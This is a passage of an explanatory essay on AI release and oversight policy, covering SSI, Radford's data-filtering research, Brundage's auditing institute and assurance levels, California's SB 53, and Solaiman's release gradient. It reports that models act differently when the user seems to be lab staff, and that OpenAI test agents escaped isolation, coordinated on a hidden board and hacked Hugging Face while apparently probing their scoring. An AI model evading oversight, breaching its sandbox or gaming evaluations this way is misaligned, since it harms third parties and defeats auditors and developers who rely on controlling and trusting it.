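Secrecy has some benefits. A company without a product exposes no users to harm, and one that keeps its best ideas to itself doesn't hand them to less careful developers. If Sutskever is right that safety and capability both depend on generalization, publishing the safety work might speed up the race he wants to avoid. But models can be dangerous before they are released, because someone may steal the weights or staff may lose control of a system during testing. And if SSI finds a good way to align AI, other companies would need to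 know about it, since Sutskever expects several of them to build superintelligence at about the same time.

The best outside evidence about SSI's research comes from Nvidia, which said it invested after "rare access" to the closely guarded work. Nvidia's engineers are well qualified to judge technical work, but the company also sells the hardware SSI needs, and Globes thought it would probably get its money back through those sales. Nvidia's investment suggests that SSI's research is promising, but it is much weaker evidence that the research is safe.

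SSI can show its work to outsiders without publishing it, as it did when Nvidia visited. It could give independent safety researchers the same confidential access and let them report whether its claims are accurate, but it has not announced any such arrangement.

### Radford's independent research

Radford has said very little in public about AI risk or about how companies should release powerful models. Besides GPT-2, he led several of OpenAI's best-known projects, including the first GPT and Whisper, which transcribes speech. He rarely gives interviews, and he left OpenAI in December 2024 without a public quarrel. His research since then is not good evidence of his views on AI policy.

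In April 2026 Radford, Nick Levine and David Duvenaud released talkie, a language model trained only on text from before 1931. It has 13 billion parameters, almost nine times as many as GPT-2, and was trained on 260 billion tokens, which are words and pieces of words. Anyone can download the weights. The cutoff is legally convenient because works published in 1930 entered the US public domain at the start of 2026.

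It is also useful scientifically. When a modern model solves a problem, researchers often can't tell whether it worked out the answer or was trained on something similar from the web. Talkie was trained on nothing from the web. It learned from old books and newspapers published before the programming language Python appeared in 1991. If you show a model like talkie a few short Python programs and it writes a different one that works, it must have generalized from your examples and those old texts.

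The test depends on accurate dates for the texts. A scanned Victorian novel may come with a modern introduction, and a few such pages could give a model knowledge it shouldn't have. Failures are also hard to interpret, since the model might do badly because of errors in the scans or because 13 billion parameters is small by current standards.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, January 2026) is also about choosing a model's training data. Rathi and Radford tried to stop a model from learning one subject while it learned everything else. Neil Rathi works at Anthropic and Stanford, and the two thank Sutskever for feedback in the acknowledgements.

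Developers usually train a model on everything and then teach it to refuse dangerous requests. The dangerous knowledge stays in the weights, so a clever prompt or some further training can bring it out. Developers can instead remove dangerous documents before training, but this throws away a lot of harmless text and misses short dangerous passages in otherwise harmless pages. Models can learn from such short passages, as GPT-2 did when it picked up some French from phrases scattered through English web pages.

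Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. They couldn't afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to preserve neighbouring subjects such as biology. The method had three main steps:

1. **Labelling examples.** They took an existing model and used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features people can describe. About 600 features had to do with medicine. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one.
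2. **Training a cheap filter.** Running that tool over all the training data would have cost too much, so they used the labels to train a small classifier that could.
3. **Training without the medical tokens.** In one version the new model could read the medical tokens but didn't learn to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaced them.

They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, slightly larger than GPT-2 and built on a modified version of its design. The largest model with blanked-out tokens was so bad at medical text that an unfiltered model could match it with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the figure was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Their scores fell slightly in biology but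 not in other subjects.

The filter became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for its use on much larger ones. It also held up fairly well against an attacker who has the model's weights and retrains it on medical text. The attacker needed 13 times as much text to restore the missing ability as with a leading method of "unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge after training.

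Still, a model with 1.8 billion parameters is tiny by current standards. Rathi and Radford warn that a much more capable one might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages that get past the filter, or from material a user gives it. It may also be harder to separate the knowledge needed for a biological weapon from the knowledge needed for a vaccine than to separate medicine from biology. They recommend using filtering alongside other safeguards.

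They also suggest a way to release models whose knowledge has both good and bad uses. The public would get a filtered model, and trusted users would get a fully capable one, which the developer could make by training the filtered model on the missing material. Anthropic divides users similarly between Fable and Mythos, but both have the same weights. Someone who got past the safeguards on a filtered model would find much less of the knowledge that can be misused.

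## Miles Brundage and Irene Solaiman in AI policy

Miles Brundage and Irene Solaiman, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2019 report on releasing GPT-2, both still work on AI policy. Brundage runs a nonprofit that advocates independent audits of AI companies' safety claims. Solaiman works at Hugging Face, where developers publish models for others to download, and has written about the many options between keeping a model secret and releasing all of it publicly.

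### Why Brundage left

Brundage was OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI) when he left in October 2024, after more than six years there. AGI usually means AI that matches people at most kinds of work.

Brundage wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he wanted to publish more freely. He thought it reasonable for a company to review what its researchers publish, and had helped write OpenAI's rules, but the limits had become too much for him. He also wanted to be less biased, and to be seen as less biased, because people often dismiss urgent warnings from AI companies as hype. And he had already told OpenAI's executives and board what he thought they needed to do.

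Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI laboratory was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't ready either. He didn't expect OpenAI's leaders to disagree, and he distinguished being unready in 2024 from being on course to be unready when AGI arrives. He still recommended OpenAI as a place to work, and his departure was much friendlier than Jan Leike's five months earlier.

OpenAI broke up Brundage's AGI Readiness team. Its economists went to work under the company's new chief economist, and the rest joined other teams. A policy researcher who had worked with Brundage later resigned too, partly because OpenAI had broken up the team.

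### The argument over GPT-2's history

In March 2025 Brundage accused OpenAI of rewriting the history of GPT-2. He was objecting to OpenAI's post *How we think about safety and alignment*, which says the company used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, the only way to prepare was to practise on weaker systems by treating them with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and the post gives GPT-2 as the example. The post says OpenAI now expects gradual progress and therefore favours iterative deployment, in which a company learns how to make its next system safe by putting the current one into use.

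Brundage replied that the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, and none of its caution was based on expecting a sudden jump. He liked most of the post, but worried that it put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to delay a release, and that the company would "just keep shipping" unless there was overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

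He was right about the motive, because the misuses OpenAI feared in 2019 had nothing to do with a sudden jump to AGI. But his account is slightly too simple. OpenAI didn't describe its plan as a staged release until May, and the stages were four sizes of one model, whereas iterative deployment usually means learning from a series of models in everyday use. The idea that OpenAI was practising also has some truth to it, as Cameron's account in Shevlane's thesis suggests, though practice makes sense whether progress is sudden or gradual.

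OpenAI seems to have edited the passage. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted a version in which OpenAI "didn't release" GPT-2. The current text reads "initially didn't release", which is more accurate because anyone could download the full model nine months later.

Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, raised a different problem with OpenAI's post. He told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models often and changes little each time. If the next model is very different, experience with the current one may not help much.

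### An institute for audits

Brundage co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in 2025 and is its executive director. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that when AVERI launched in January 2026, it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought to cover 14 staff and two years of work.

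AVERI researches and promotes audits, but Brundage told Kahn that it wasn't interested in conducting them itself. He expects accounting firms, testing laboratories and startups to do that. He was slightly less strict in *The Launch of AVERI*, saying that the institute wasn't trying to be the auditor "exactly" but planned some pilot projects with companies to show that audits could work.

Its donors include foundations, individual investors, an insurer that specialises in AI, and current and former employees of AI companies, though no executives. No single donor provides most of the money. OpenAI, Anthropic and three other companies also offered free use of their models. This is a small conflict of interest, but it would be larger if the organisation were an auditor rather than a think tank.

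Brundage supports audits partly because of competition between companies. In his departure post, he argued that companies cut corners on safety because they assume their rivals will and have no way to check. If each company could trust an auditor's report on the others, it would have less reason to hurry.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe how an auditor could use confidential information to check a developer's claims about safety and security, and judge its practices against outside standards. The audit would cover the whole company, including how it makes decisions, how it protects its models from theft, and how its staff use unreleased models.

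They propose four levels of assurance, so that readers of an audit know how far to trust it:

1. **Limited assurance.** An auditor spends a few weeks or months testing several versions of one system, with its safety filters on and off, and can read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The company provides some confidential information about the system. The auditor might report finding no evidence that it can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. But the auditor mostly takes the company's word for things, and could miss abilities that only skilled prompting brings out.
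2. **Moderate assurance.** The audit takes months. The auditor can remove every safeguard, read samples of the training records and interview staff in several departments. Repeating some of the company's own tests shows whether it reported only the flattering results. The auditor also checks that the model under test is the one customers are using. A problem could still go unnoticed in something the auditor didn't sample, and so could a model trained in secret.
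3. **High assurance.** Auditors stay for years. They can see the weights, the training data and internal messages about safety, and can investigate anything else that worries them. They follow major decisions as the company makes them, and track its use of computing power so that it can't easily hide a large training run. A company would need very sophisticated deception to fool them, such as tampering with the monitoring system.
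4. **Very high assurance.** Auditors assume that the company may be trying to cheat. Several independent teams make surprise inspections, take samples of hardware apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. This level is meant for cases such as an agreement between the United States and China, where neither side would take the other's word.

Brundage and his colleagues recommend limited assurance for all frontier developers and, soon, moderate assurance for the most advanced. They estimate, very roughly, that a limited audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a moderate one $1 million or more. The two highest levels, high and very high assurance, could cost several million dollars a year, which is little for companies that spend billions on computing. The larger obstacle is that nobody can yet carry out audits at those levels. In January 2026, Brundage and his colleagues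 thought high assurance might be possible by early 2027 and very high by late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

### Access, independence and pace

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko collected several objections to this proposal, most of which also apply to Brundage's plan.

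Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks auditors mainly need to talk to people, and that giving them a million documents is as useless as giving them none. Brundage and his colleagues include interviews at every level, though only a few at the lowest.

The model itself may be harder to examine. In August 2026 the nonprofit laboratory Transluce reported that models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The differences were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI laboratory. Some older models' written reasoning mentioned recognising the user, but newer models' reasoning no longer does. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the field doesn't really know how to solve this. An auditor with complete access to a company could therefore still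 be misled about its model.

Access can also threaten auditors' independence. Chiodo described auditors who get a desk and a badge, go for drinks with the staff on Fridays, and find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends. The law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". This is a problem for Brundage's proposal because its higher levels require auditors to stay for years. Using several teams would help, as would the body he and his co-authors want to create to check the auditors.

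Paying for audits is another difficulty. Many assessment organisations are small and could easily come to depend financially on the companies they assess, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*. Even if the fee doesn't depend on the findings, an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues would forbid companies to pay their auditors directly at the high-assurance level, and want progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to fund audits. They also acknowledge that, with so few frontier developers, an audit firm would struggle to keep its income from any one of them below 10% or 15%, the usual limits in other industries.

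People who understand frontier models well enough to audit them have often worked for the companies that build them, or soon will. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the auditing paper and advised AVERI at its launch, has since moved to OpenAI. Several other co-authors work for organisations that already test AI models and would presumably get more work if audits became common. They aren't neutral about their argument, though that doesn't make it wrong.

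Brundage and colleagues accept that an audit can go out of date within days. They want its conclusions to lapse automatically when the company makes an important change to the system, with software checking for changes between full reviews, but nobody has agreed on what counts as an important change. Audits can also be too slow to finish before a release. Anthropic put a Mythos-class model on general sale nine weeks after announcing the first one, while a moderate-assurance audit takes months. Auditors could keep up only if they were already inside the company when it trained the model.

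If an audit finds something alarming, somebody still has to act on it. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, argues that audits produce information but don't by themselves hold anyone to account. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who once led responsible-AI work at Meta, likewise says outside testing alone won't make frontier models safe (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026).

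Brundage hopes that insurers, investors and large customers will insist on audits, and he supports some government requirements, especially for AI that governments buy. But he wrote in January 2026 that requiring government approval before a release would rarely, if ever, be right for AI. Five months later, Amodei asked for the government to have the power to block releases. Under Brundage's approach, a company with a bad audit might lose customers or insurance but could usually still release its model.

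### What California requires

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and relies little on outside checks. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report on the risks of new models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), those reports must describe the role of third-party evaluators "if any", so a company that used none can say so.

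Large developers must also send the state summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, normally every three months. These cover risks from models that a company uses only internally. The company does the assessing itself, whereas Brundage wants auditors to examine this area, among others.

California had considered stricter rules. The law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual third-party audits. An early version of SB 53 also required independent audits, according to Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025), but legislators removed that requirement before the bill became law.

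Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without third-party verification, California may be able to enforce the law only in egregious cases. The advocacy group also points out that a company can write a plan that commits it to almost nothing, or drop a commitment by publishing a new plan. An auditor could catch a company breaking its plan but couldn't do much about a weak plan unless the law also set a minimum standard.

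*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is more favourable. It describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws while AI changes too fast to write detailed rules with confidence, but concludes that California still needs stronger arrangements for evaluating AI. By October 2026, California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory audits, News From The States reported in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

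### Solaiman's range of release options

After OpenAI, Solaiman worked at the property company Zillow. She joined Hugging Face in 2022 and became its Chief Policy Officer in 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* had named Hugging Face as one of the groups that adopted a staged release similar to GPT-2's.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman's best-known work on the subject, replaces the choice between open and closed release with six levels of access. Hugging Face funded the paper, but the analysis is Solaiman's own, not company policy. Brundage commented on a draft.

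| Level | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, though they may know the model exists | Google's image generator Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | More over time, as the developer studies the risks | GPT-2 in 2019 |
| Hosted | Use the model through the developer's website or app | Midjourney, an image generator |
| Cloud or API | Connect their own software to the model, and sometimes adapt it | GPT-3 at its launch |
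| Downloadable | Run and alter the model themselves | GPT-2 now |
| Fully open | Download everything, including the training data | BLOOM, a language model built by more than 1,000 researchers |

Further down the table, outsiders can study a model more thoroughly, but its developer has less control over how people use it. A company that hosts a model can watch for misuse and cut users off. Once people have downloaded the weights, the company can do neither, and users can also remove the safety filters. Solaiman still doesn't conclude that closed models are the responsible choice, because they concentrate power in a few large, mostly Western companies whose systems people use worldwide.

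GPT-2 appears in the table twice because OpenAI's decision changed its level. It is downloadable rather than fully open because OpenAI did not release the training data. One weakness of the scheme is that staged release describes how access changes over time, while the other levels describe what people can do at a given moment. In February 2019 the public could download the smallest GPT-2 model but had no access to the three larger ones, so no single level describes what OpenAI had done.

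Solaiman found that developers, especially large companies with powerful models, restricted access to language models more often after GPT-2's staged release. OpenAI may have set an example, but companies were also starting to see these models as valuable products, so the timing alone doesn't show why they restricted access.

Solaiman and several colleagues took the idea further in *Beyond Release* (2025), which separates releasing a model from making it usable. They consider whether people have the computing power and technical skill to run a model, and whether it is useful for what they want to do. Most people may be unable to run a huge model with public weights because they can't afford the hardware, while millions can use a model with private weights through a free chat page. GPT-2 can now be downloaded, and the full version runs on an ordinary laptop.

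This matters for policy because misuse depends on how many people can actually use a model, as Clark concluded when he looked back at GPT-2.

### Hugging Face in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had supposedly isolated them from one another. About 700 joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test.

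OpenAI was running the agents behind the attack in its own evaluation, and they still harmed another company. This casts doubt on the assumption that a developer has a model under control until it releases it, and supports Brundage's argument for auditing what companies do with models internally. The attack offers little evidence on whether developers should publish weights, except that a site holding so many people's models is an attractive target.

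A Senate letter the same month raised a problem that does come from open hosting, the use of models to make sexual deepfakes. A platform can take such a model down, but it can't delete the copies people already have. Filters on the model don't help much either, because users can switch them off. Solaiman had also warned in 2023 that a filter may be unable to tell consensual sexual images from non-consensual ones. Some developers attach licences that forbid harmful uses, but to enforce one they would have to find out what people are doing with a model on their own computers.
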